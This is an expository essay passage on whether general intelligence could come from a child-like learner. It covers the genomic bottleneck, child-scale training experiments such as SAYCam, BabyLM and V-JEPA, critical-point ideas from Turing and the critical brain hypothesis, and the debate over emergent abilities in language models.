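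PLATO supports part of each side's case. It learned that objects are solid, so a baby could in principle learn this too, and in far less than two months. But PLATO learned quickly only because the researchers had given it the outlines of objects, and finding those outlines in a real scene may be the harder problem. PLATO therefore did not test McCarthy's bet that a blank slate would take a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist. Later video models learned some physical expectations without built-in objects, so perception like PLATO's helps but isn't necessary.

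### Less than a gigabyte

Whatever a baby inherits has to come mostly through its genes, and Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how little they can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four kinds, so each carries 2 bits:

$$3\times10^{9}\times2 = 6\times10^{9}\text{ bits}\approx 0.75\text{ gigabytes}.$$

To list the brain's connections, the genome would have to name the target of each of about 100 trillion synapses, at 37 bits apiece:

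$$10^{14}\times37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\text{ bits}\approx 460{,}000\text{ gigabytes}.$$

The list would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else and the list left out the strength of each synapse. Zador puts the gap at a million or more, which is slightly too high on these figures. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It does not affect every animal. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has about 200 million bits in its genome, and a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons would need only about 90,000.

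Because of the bottleneck, a human baby cannot inherit a finished brain, specified synapse by synapse, whereas an emulation of the practising lawyer would start with a copy of hers. Most of the detail in the baby's brain must come from growth and experience, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a learner.

But the genome's 0.75 gigabytes still leave plenty of room for rules. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The genome can also hold six times as many binary digits as Turing thought his conversational machine would need. Minsky cites a 1986 finding by Thomas Landauer that people memorise no more than about 2 bits a second, or at most 4 billion bits in a lifetime. The genome can hold more than that, although much of it serves other purposes and Landauer's figure may not cover skills such as walking. So the genome's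 limited capacity doesn't show that Turing was right to suppose a newborn's mind contains "rather little mechanism".

Zador thinks the inherited rules account for much of what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Deer mice of one species dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them. He also argues that natural selection favors inborn ability, because a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, unless the slower species ends up better in the long run.

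These examples concern tasks that an animal's ancestors faced repeatedly, whereas general intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar ones, so a spider's skill at hunting is not evidence that children inherit a skill at law. Cases where an inherited structure helps an animal learn are more relevant. Young rats form a map of space in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest. They inherit the tendency to make such maps, but each map depends on where the rat has been. Zador thinks the bottleneck may favour general rules, since the genome is too small to hold a separate plan for each part of the cortex. The ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex fit this idea.

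### Can a small genome store a skill?

Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea with artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a second, much smaller network to serve as its genome. Every unit in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two units and calculated how strongly they should be connected, so it could generate all the large network's weights from about 2,000 numbers of its own.

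The team trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the process. The final small network produced a large one that read 94 percent of digits correctly before any further training. A network with random weights gets 10 percent, and a fully trained one about 98. Even when the team compressed the weights more than a thousandfold, the generated network scored 79 percent before further training.

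A compact set of rules can therefore store a skill. But Shuvaev and colleagues also hoped that compressing the wiring into such rules would keep only its most generally useful features and so produce a better learner. In a harder test with colour photographs, the compressed networks began with a high score but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. When the team retrained the digit network to recognise clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights. It seemed to have inherited something closer to a specific skill, like a spider's hunting, than to a child's ability to learn.

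The photograph network gave a more hopeful result. The team used its genome to set only the first one or two layers of a new network, which then had to learn to read house numbers. The new network learned faster than one whose first layers were copied directly from the photograph network. Inheriting the last two layers made learning worse than starting from random weights. The early layers of such networks usually detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for many tasks, while the last layers are specific to the original task. If this holds more widely, a child machine should inherit general ways of processing what it senses and learn specific answers from experience. These experiments achieved far less compression than the human genome would need, which is about 600,000-fold.

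### Evolution outside, childhood inside

Nobody knows which rules the human genome contains, so Dupoux and colleagues propose searching automatically for a good starting state. Their Systems A, B and M depend on one another from the start, so a learner that began in a random state would probably never begin to learn.

They would therefore run one learning process inside another. A set of numbers, $\phi$, stands for the genome and specifies a learner at birth. In the inner loop, the learner lives in a simulated world and changes through experience. In the outer loop, a search program scores how the whole life went and adjusts $\phi$ for the next generation:

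$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\text{life}(\phi)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the learner did well over its life. Engineers would design only the worlds and the score. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable worlds and gradually making them more varied, so that the parts of the learner can evolve together.

The cost is high because an entire life provides a single data point for the outer loop. Suppose a childhood lasts the 8,000 waking hours of a two-year-old, and one computer can simulate it a hundred times faster than real time. A childhood then takes 80 hours of computing. If the search tries 1,000 starting states in each generation and runs for 1,000 generations, it needs

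$$1{,}000\times1{,}000\times80 = 80\text{ million computer-hours}.$$

An engineer who already knew the right starting state would need only 80 hours of computer time. Searching for that state with 1,000 computers running at once would take 80,000 hours, or about nine years. Adding 9,000 more computers would not shorten the search, because the program cannot choose the next generation until the current one has grown up. If luck affects how a life turns out, each starting state must also be tested over several lives before its score is reliable.

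Limiting each learner's life to 80 waking hours, about its first week, would cut the same search to 33 days. But the search would then favour learners that perform well in their first week, for the same reason that Zador's faster starters win, and might well produce something more like a colt than a child. It would miss slow starters that would have overtaken the others at eighteen months.

AI research already has an outer loop of the kind Turing described, since people try out designs, publish the results and build on the ones that work. One success is the convolutional network, which engineers based partly on the visual cortex. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each position. This bias is built in before training, and people found it without simulating a child's development. Emulating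 a newborn's brain, if anyone could do it, would avoid the search for such biases, because evolution has already carried it out.

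## What can be learned from the amount of data a child gets?

Engineers can test part of the child-like proposal without raising a robot or simulating evolution. They can train an ordinary learning program on roughly as much experience as a child gets and see which abilities it acquires. If the program acquires an ability, a child could in principle learn it too, though perhaps in a different way. A failure proves less, because the program may be a poor learner or its data may lack something that children get.

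### Thousands of times more words

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child hears 20 to 70 million words by age ten. Developers typically train current large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is 14,000 to 50,000 times what the ten-year-old has heard.

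*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller ratio, between 1,000 and 10,000, partly because it puts the child's input at up to 100 million words. Both estimates show a very large gap, but researchers disagree about what it means.

A word count leaves out most of a child's experience. When a parent says "cup", the child may be looking at the cup, holding it or trying to throw it, and the parent responds to what the child does. The child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. A language model, meanwhile, uses much of its text to learn things that no ten-year-old knows, including law, medicine and several programming languages. The ratio of their word counts is therefore a poor measure of data efficiency, which is how much a learner can do with a given amount of experience. To compare data efficiency, researchers have to train the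 machine on something like a child's data and test it on something children can do.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong and colleagues used recordings from SAYCam, a collection of roughly 500 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for an hour or two a week. They took 61 hours from one child, S, between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which was about 1 percent of the child's waking hours in that period. This gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances containing about 225,000 words.

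They wanted to know whether a fairly generic network could work out which words go with which things. One part of their model turns a video frame into a list of numbers, $v$, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length, $u$. Training makes the two lists similar if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and different if they don't. For frame $i$, the error to be reduced is

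$$-\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the utterance that goes with the frame, the sum runs over all the utterances in the current batch, and $\tau$ is a fixed number that controls how much small differences matter. A matching error makes each utterance pick out its own frame.

Suppose a batch has only two utterances, "look at the ball" and "eat your cereal", and a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and 0.4 to the second. With $\tau = 0.07$, the model gives the correct utterance a probability of 81 percent. If training widens the difference from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability rises to 99 percent. The data has no label showing which object in the frame is the ball, but the child hears "ball" in the kitchen, in the garden and on the beach, and over many such scenes the common element is the ball.

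In the main test, the model received a word and four frames from the child's recordings and had to choose the frame that matched the word. The test covered 22 common words, such as "car", "crib" and "stairs". The model was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a similar kind of model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent. CLIP's training data had more than 10,000 captions for each utterance that the first model learned from.

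When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7 percent, so the model must have learned from words and sights that occurred together.

CLIP led only narrowly on the first test, but that test favored the child's model because the test frames came from the same home as the training frames. A second test used pictures of single objects on a white background, as many laboratory studies of infants do. The child's model scored 34.7 percent on 64 words, and CLIP scored 99.4 percent. The child's model got more than half the answers right for only 16 of the 64 words, though some of the words were very rare in its training data, with only three examples each for "pizza" and "kayak".

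The model's mistakes also show how little it understood. It confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing in sand. It represented an utterance by averaging its words, so it could not distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". The researchers expect verbs and abstract words to be harder for it, since it learns from separate still frames. It had learned what some nouns refer to, which is part of learning a language, but it could not understand or produce a sentence.

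### Learning to see before learning words

The vision network in this model had already learned from the child's video without any labels. To test what it had learned, Vong and colleagues added a simple classifier trained on labelled frames. The classifier identified the right frame 81.6 percent of the time, and 65.9 percent of the time when trained with only 1 percent of the labels. So the network had learned to distinguish many of the things in the child's home, and a small number of labels was enough to train a classifier to identify them.

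Researchers at New York University had studied this kind of vision for some years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used SAYCam video without its sound to study how high-level visual representations could develop. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake argued that networks can learn such representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases. Their argument weakens the case that children must inherit visual categories, but it does not cover everything children do with what they see, such as reaching for an object or remembering where it went.

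### Other children and larger recordings

One child's home might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three SAYCam children, then trained separate models on each child's data. On a harder test with 41 words, the best model for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 percent, where guessing would again score 25 percent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

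They also checked whether the model for S had merely memorised its training videos. A model that learned only from other videos of the same child scored 57.1 percent on the original test, almost the same as one that learned from the videos used to make the test (56.9 percent). Training on both sets, about 3.5 times as much data as the original, raised the score to only 63.2 percent. The extra hours came from the same rooms and included similar conversations, so they may have taught the model little new. Some of the words may also be hard for any model to match to these frames, since even CLIP did only slightly better.

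A built-in bias can help a little. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave their model candidate objects, much as PLATO's designers had supplied it with the outlines of objects. They also tracked these objects for a short time around each utterance, because a parent may name a toy several seconds before or after it comes into view. Their model beat the original, which worked without any built-in objects, by only 2.6 percentage points on a test with 15 categories.

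Vong's model also went through the same recordings many times, while a child experiences each day only once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model learned words in a single pass through a child's recordings, in chronological order. Repetition is therefore useful but not essential for learning words.

The largest collection is now BabyView, with more than 800 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses it to train several models that connect language with vision. BabyView averages about 26 hours per child, less than half of what Vong and colleagues had for S. A model trained on all of it gets more varied experience than theirs, but no child learns from small samples of 31 children's lives. Recording many more hours of a few children would better test whether one child's experience is enough.

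### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM competition tests how much language a model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. It began in 2023 and has two standard tracks, which allow 10 million and 100 million words of training text. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited how many times a model may train on the same text, usually to ten. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words, counting repeats.

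The organisers supply a collection of text, but teams may use their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28 million words of the 100-million-word version are speech to children, and that the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. An analysis found more hateful and toxic sentences in the collection than in the text used to train some larger models, and the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.

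One of the main tests presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In the first competition, the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words, according to Warstadt and colleagues. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of that year's entries did about as well on the grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that much of English grammar can be learned from about as many words as a child hears, without built-in rules of grammar.

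The same models did much worse on other tests. They fell short of both Llama and people on tasks that require understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gets half the answers right, they scored below 60 percent. In work presented at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant. A child may learn about heat by touching a stove, but a model that only reads has to find such facts in its training text, and a small collection leaves most of them out.

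BabyLM models also lack the kind of learning that a general intelligence needs most, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. Large language models can often do this from examples in their instructions, without further training. The organisers tried to test BabyLM models for this ability and concluded that their training data was too limited for it to develop robustly. They cite research that found the internal mechanism behind it only after a model had been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child would need centuries to hear that much language, yet children learn new games from a few examples. A better design might develop the ability from less text.

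### Which designs did best?

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The organisers retrained it under the 2025 limits, and its best version scored 63.0 on the combined language tasks with 100 million words. The 2025 winner for those tasks, which also learns by filling in hidden words, scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the best score was 58.3, less than five points below the best score with 100 million. It came from a model whose training program increasingly hid the words that were hardest for it to predict.

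Training a model to fill in hidden words seems to work well with small amounts of data. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which drew 18 teams, the two highest-ranked models used the words on both sides of a gap, although the third predicted text from left to right. Hiding different words each time a model reads a sentence may help, because it turns one sentence into many exercises.

Many teams have trained models on easy text first and harder text later, to imitate the way children learn. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but the best results came from changes to the model's design or its training objective. Ordering the text may still help some models slightly, but it has not closed much of the gap with people.

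Charpentier and colleagues reach no conclusion about whether speech to children is especially good training text. The competition isn't well suited to testing this because a team may change the text and the model at the same time. A clean test would train the same model on equal amounts of transcribed speech to children and other text. Even then, the transcripts would lack the tone of voice, gestures and shared situation that may make such speech useful to a child.

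The organisers also tried to supply some of what text leaves out. One track added pictures, and another let a model learn from a larger model's responses. In the winning entry of the second track, a small model completed stories and Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Gul and colleagues report that no entry that learned from a larger model outperformed the best text-only models, and that none with pictures outperformed the organisers' example models. The organisers merged both tracks into the main competition for 2026, partly because so few teams had entered them.

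These results are weak evidence against the idea that seeing and being answered help children learn language. Most of the pictures were captioned images from the web, and the vision network supplied by the organisers may have held the models back. Scoring a story is also very different from noticing that a child has misunderstood a word and explaining it, as a parent does. If such teaching did help, part of the gain would come from the teacher's own training on far more text. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust language patterns from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for a child.

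### Expecting objects to last

Babies also learn, or inherit, expectations about how objects behave. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether a general video model could learn such expectations without built-in core knowledge. Their model, V-JEPA, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. One network turns the video into an abstract description, and another predicts the description of the hidden part rather than its pixels, so the model can ignore details that it could never predict.

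The researchers tested V-JEPA with pairs of possible and impossible videos, as DeepMind had tested PLATO. They measured its surprise as the distance between its prediction and what came next:

$$\text{surprise} = \lVert p(f(\text{past})) - f(\text{future})\rVert$$

The model was right if the impossible video surprised it more, so guessing would score 50 percent.

V-JEPA scored 98 percent on the IntPhys tests, and 66 and 62 percent on two other sets. A model that predicted pixels and two that combined language with video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. It was close to chance on tests of whether objects are solid and how they collide, although psychologists have reported that infants have expectations about both. The study is therefore good evidence that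 a general learner can acquire part of core knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether babies inherit the rest.

A version of V-JEPA that learned from only 128 hours of online tutorials still scored over 70 percent on each property the researchers considered. However, it went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training the same as for their larger collections, equivalent to 30 years of video. The scores are also each model's best, because the researchers let it use whatever length of preceding video gave the highest score on each property.

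### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a harder set of 1,416 videos because V-JEPA and similar models had achieved nearly perfect scores on the original IntPhys. Its scenes are more complex, and in some the camera moves. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used IntPhys 2 to test whether a model learns more from a child's view of the world than from internet videos. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and compared it with three other models.

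| Who took the test | Video used for training | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours from several large collections | 52% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| VideoMAE, a model that predicts pixels | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| People | none | 96% |

All four models scored at or just above chance. V-JEPA 2 did no better than models trained on a few hundred hours of video, though a person awake for sixteen hours a day would need almost 300 years to watch all the video it was trained on. As of December 2025, neither more video nor more childlike video was enough to raise these designs well above chance.

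This doesn't mean that V-JEPA had learned nothing before, or less than the babies in laboratory experiments. Baillargeon's babies watched a simple screen and a box, which is closer to the first IntPhys than to the second. Babies can't take a classification test, so the human score doesn't show how they would do. But infants learn in a world where the light changes and their own heads keep moving. A model whose expectations break down under such conditions has probably learned something narrower than a general idea of objects. The way the test measures surprise could also explain part of the failure. Su and colleagues found that the models responded almost identically to the possible and impossible videos in a pair, so a little noise could determine which one counted as more surprising.

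### Watching without choosing

All of the video models here learn from what someone else chose to look at or film. This partly helps when the video comes from a child's head camera, because the child turns towards a toy, picks it up and brings it close, and the camera records the resulting view. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) studied this with eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. It compared training images centred on where toddlers looked with images based on adult gaze and on random eye movements, and concluded that the toddlers' way of looking helps a network learn about objects. Vong and colleagues likewise accept that their model benefited from the child's actions and attention.

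But the model has no way to seek out the examples it lacks. A child who was unsure whether "hand" meant the hand or the sand could hold up a clean hand and see what a parent called it. The model can learn only from what was recorded, and the 61 hours did not contain enough helpful examples. Dupoux and colleagues likewise argue that no system that only observes can choose which data to get next.

Su and colleagues suggest that models may need a record of the child's movements along with the video, and BabyView includes motion-sensor data. A model could use this data to learn what the child did, but it still couldn't try something different. Researchers could measure how much this matters by letting one copy of a learning program control a simulated infant's body and training a second copy on exactly what the first one saw, felt and did. If the first learned much more, no collection of recordings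 could fully replace what a child learns by choosing its own actions.

The abilities in these studies also belong to separate models. One model matches nouns to pictures, another judges sentences, and a third detects that a ball has vanished. Each has its own data and training program, and none uses what another has learned. A four-year-old can do all three and combine them to follow the rules of a new game. None of these models comes near that, so they offer evidence only about particular ingredients of intelligence. The evidence is strongest for grammar and much more doubtful for physical expectations.

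## Is there a critical point at which general intelligence appears?

Models trained on about as much data as a child gets have learned separate skills that don't combine. Some supporters of brain simulation and child machines expect a larger or more experienced system to combine such skills once it passes a critical point. This idea is at least as old as the proposal for a child machine.

### Turing's atomic pile

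In 1950 Turing responded to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys it.

Turing compared ideas to neutrons. He supposed that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea leads on average to less than one further idea, and that a few are supercritical, meaning that one idea may lead to a whole theory. He thought animal minds were very definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

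Turing's critical point is where a mind becomes unusually inventive, not where general intelligence begins. He placed most people below it, yet most people can learn an unfamiliar job. If he was right, a machine could also have general intelligence while remaining below the critical point.

### How a chain reaction becomes critical

A nuclear chain reaction is a branching process, in which each event can trigger others. Let $s$ be the average number of events that each one triggers. A single starting event leads on average to $s$ more, those lead to $s^2$, and so on. If $s$ is below 1, the expected total is

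$$1+s+s^2+s^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The total is 10 events when $s$ is 0.9 and 100 when $s$ is 0.99. Above 1 the sum has no limit and a chain can grow without bound, though many chains still die out early. If $s$ is 1.1 and the number of events each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for independent chance events, about 82 percent of chains die out. In practice, even a chain that keeps growing eventually stops because it runs out of fuel or destroys the pile.

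So $s$ can rise smoothly while the system's behaviour changes in kind, which is what a critical point requires. But an observer could see the change coming, because the average chain in the pile becomes ten times longer as $s$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. A mind that worked like this would seem somewhat intelligent before it crossed the threshold.

Applying the formula to a mind requires measuring $s$ for ideas, but Turing did not explain how to count them. A program that answers every number with two larger numbers has an $s$ of 2 and can continue forever, but it has no intelligence, so the count would have to include only new and useful ideas. An experimenter could give a machine a mathematical result, have experts count the worthwhile results it derived, and then feed those back to it. The answer would depend on what the experts considered worthwhile, and a machine might be supercritical in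 algebra but subcritical in cooking. Until there is an agreed way to measure $s$, researchers cannot use Turing's comparison to predict when a machine will cross the threshold.

### Size, detail or experience?

Charles Simon gave a more recent version in his 2021 article *Can AGI take the next step toward genuine intelligence?* Simon developed Brain Simulator II, a program that combines simulated neurons with ordinary code. He proposed starting with a small system that learns about a few objects, as a three-year-old learns from playing with blocks. Developers would then enlarge the simulation to handle huge clusters of neurons until "general intelligence emerges".

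In *Development Philosophy Behind AGI*, Simon points to how little of our DNA describes the neocortex, the part of the brain he associates with thinking. He infers that general intelligence will come from millions of copies of a few fairly simple circuits. This small amount of DNA does suggest that the brain reuses its designs, but it doesn't show that enough copies of a circuit will be intelligent, or that intelligence would appear suddenly. Simon's wording is compatible with gradual improvement.

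His plan also increases the number of neurons and the learner's experience at the same time. If such a system became intelligent, nobody could tell from that alone which increase was responsible. A size threshold would be a number of neurons, synapses or adjustable weights, and an experience threshold would be an amount of practice or data.

Biological detail could have a threshold too. Markram wanted more detailed models but did not name a critical level. Some additions, such as plasticity in a model with fixed synapses, would certainly make a large difference, but they would do so by supplying a missing part rather than by reaching a critical level of detail. To find such a level, researchers would need to simulate one brain's wiring at several levels of detail, keep everything else the same, and see whether its ability to learn rose abruptly. They cannot do this for a mammal until they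 have a mammal's wiring diagram.

### The critical brain hypothesis

Neuroscientists have measured a branching ratio in brain tissue, but it describes the spread of electrical activity. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded cultures and slices of rat cortex with grids of 60 electrodes. *Critical brain networks* explains that the activity came in bursts, now known as neuronal avalanches. Beggs and Plenz divided the number of electrodes active at one moment by the number active just before, and found an average ratio close to 1. The frequency of avalanches fell roughly as their size to the power of −3/2, as it does in a branching process at its critical point, so an avalanche ten times larger was about 32 times rarer.

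These results led to the critical brain hypothesis, the idea that brains operate at or near a critical point because this helps them process information. If the ratio were much lower, signals would fade before they travelled far, and if it were higher, activity could spread out of control. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, list the supposed benefits, including sensitivity to a wide range of inputs and better transmission of information, and describe the hypothesis as continuously debated.

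Researchers disagree partly about whether the measurements show criticality at all. According to *Self-organization without conservation* (2010), some cultured networks produced no clear avalanches, and one group concluded that critical avalanches were the exception. *Symmetry breaking and avalanche shapes in modular neural networks* notes that processes with no critical point can produce the same distribution of avalanche sizes. One of the articles introduced by Erdi and Ribeiro found that the way researchers process their recordings can also distort the result.

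Other evidence suggests that brains stay near the critical point but not exactly at it. *Time-dependent branching processes* (2020) cites research that puts neural activity slightly away from criticality. For the preprint *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* (October 2026), Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. They found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. They also argue that recordings of a small area miss parts of avalanches, which makes the brain look further below criticality than it is.

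*Comment on "Critical branching captures activity in living neural networks"* reports a branching ratio below 1 in networks that a drug had made epileptic. The ratio should be above 1 if seizures were runaway avalanches, so the link with epilepsy is less simple than it sounds.

Even if the hypothesis is completely right, it does not predict a jump in intelligence. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* lists reports of avalanches in zebrafish, turtles, rodents, monkeys, people and cultured neurons. Turtles and cultured neurons do not have general intelligence, so operating near this critical point is not enough to produce it. The point also does not correspond to a particular network size, since a modeller can often bring a small network close to it by strengthening the synapses. A simulated brain may need a suitable branching ratio to work properly, just as it needs suitable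 firing rates.

### Neuron counts across species

If general intelligence appeared at a certain number of neurons, comparing animals' brains might show roughly what that number is. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made such comparisons easier by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. The table gives their approximate figures, with those for the gorilla estimated from the size of its brain.

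| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, so the total number can't be what makes people generally intelligent. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. A threshold in the number of cortical neurons is more plausible, because people have far more of them than gorillas or elephants do. But researchers using a different counting method estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. If that estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain general intelligence either, unless pilot whales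 have an intelligence we have failed to recognise.

Leaving whales aside, someone could still propose a threshold between the gorilla's 9 billion cortical neurons and our 16 billion. No living primate falls in that gap, so comparing species can't distinguish a sudden change from a steep but gradual one. Surgery provides a better test. To treat very severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex, which leaves roughly 8 billion working cortical neurons, slightly fewer than the estimate for a gorilla. Many of these children have lasting difficulties, partly because of the illness itself, but many also learn to speak and go to school, and some reach the normal range on intelligence tests.

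These children have a human brain's organisation and grow up among people who talk to them. Their abilities are strong evidence that this organisation and upbringing matter more than passing a threshold of 9 or 10 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel's work also gives no sign of a break between how human brains and other primate brains are built. She concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

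### Do children develop in jumps?

Childhood is the natural place to look for a threshold in experience. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided mental development into four stages, each with its own way of thinking. In one of his best-known tests, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Children younger than about seven often say there is now more water. Older children say the amount is the same, and Piaget took this as a sign that their thinking had been reorganised.

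Later research made the stages look less abrupt. A child may understand that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number, but still give the wrong answer about the water. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children often use several strategies during the same period and gradually rely more on the better ones. But Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar argued in 1992 that understanding the water problem shows some signs of a genuine transition. For example, children tend to get nearly all such problems right or nearly all wrong.

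If van der Maas and Molenaar are right, children may pass a critical point in understanding one concept, volume. But a three-year-old who fails every test with water can already learn new games, words and routines, so general intelligence doesn't depend on understanding volume.

Toddlers' vocabulary seems to show a clearer jump. Many children learn their first words slowly, then appear to speed up sharply during their second year. Psychologists have suggested that a change in the child causes this, such as the discovery that everything has a name. In 2007 the psychologist Bob McMurray showed that no such change is necessary. In his model, a child learns many words at once and knows each one after encountering it enough times. If few words are easy and many more are moderately hard, vocabulary growth will accelerate even though the child learns in the same way throughout.

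Suppose a child will eventually learn 10,000 words, and the ages at which the child learns them follow a bell curve with an average of 48 months and a standard deviation of 12 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how the acceleration arises.

| Age in months | Words known | Words added in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | |
| 18 | 62 | 49 |
| 24 | 228 | 166 |
| 30 | 668 | 440 |

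The child adds nine times as many words in the last period as in the first, and a parent might well call this an explosion. It happens only because a large group of moderately difficult words becomes familiar at about the same time. Children may also get better at learning words as they grow, which is consistent with the model. But the model shows that a vocabulary spurt is not, by itself, evidence of a critical point.

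### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because developers can train similar designs at many sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On tasks that require such an ability, models score little better than chance below "a certain critical threshold of scale" and well above chance beyond it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA models did until they had 68 billion.

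The abilities in Wei and colleagues' list appear at very different model sizes. Writing out their working started to help models with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the first model to beat guessing had 540 billion parameters, 13,500 times as many. Wei and colleagues also note that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. So even if every jump on their list is real, the list is evidence against one critical size for intelligence as a whole. Many small jumps at different sizes would add up to something that looks gradual.

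Some of the jumps may also reflect gaps between the models tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest, and without scores from models in between, nobody can tell how suddenly the score rose.

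### How marking can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the usual cause is the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent. If the marker gives credit only when every step is right, the chance of success is

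$$p^L.$$

For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The number of correct steps rises slowly, but the models go from almost never completing the whole task to completing it most of the time. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With 50 questions, the weakest of these models has a 56 percent chance of scoring zero, so it may seem to lack the ability entirely.

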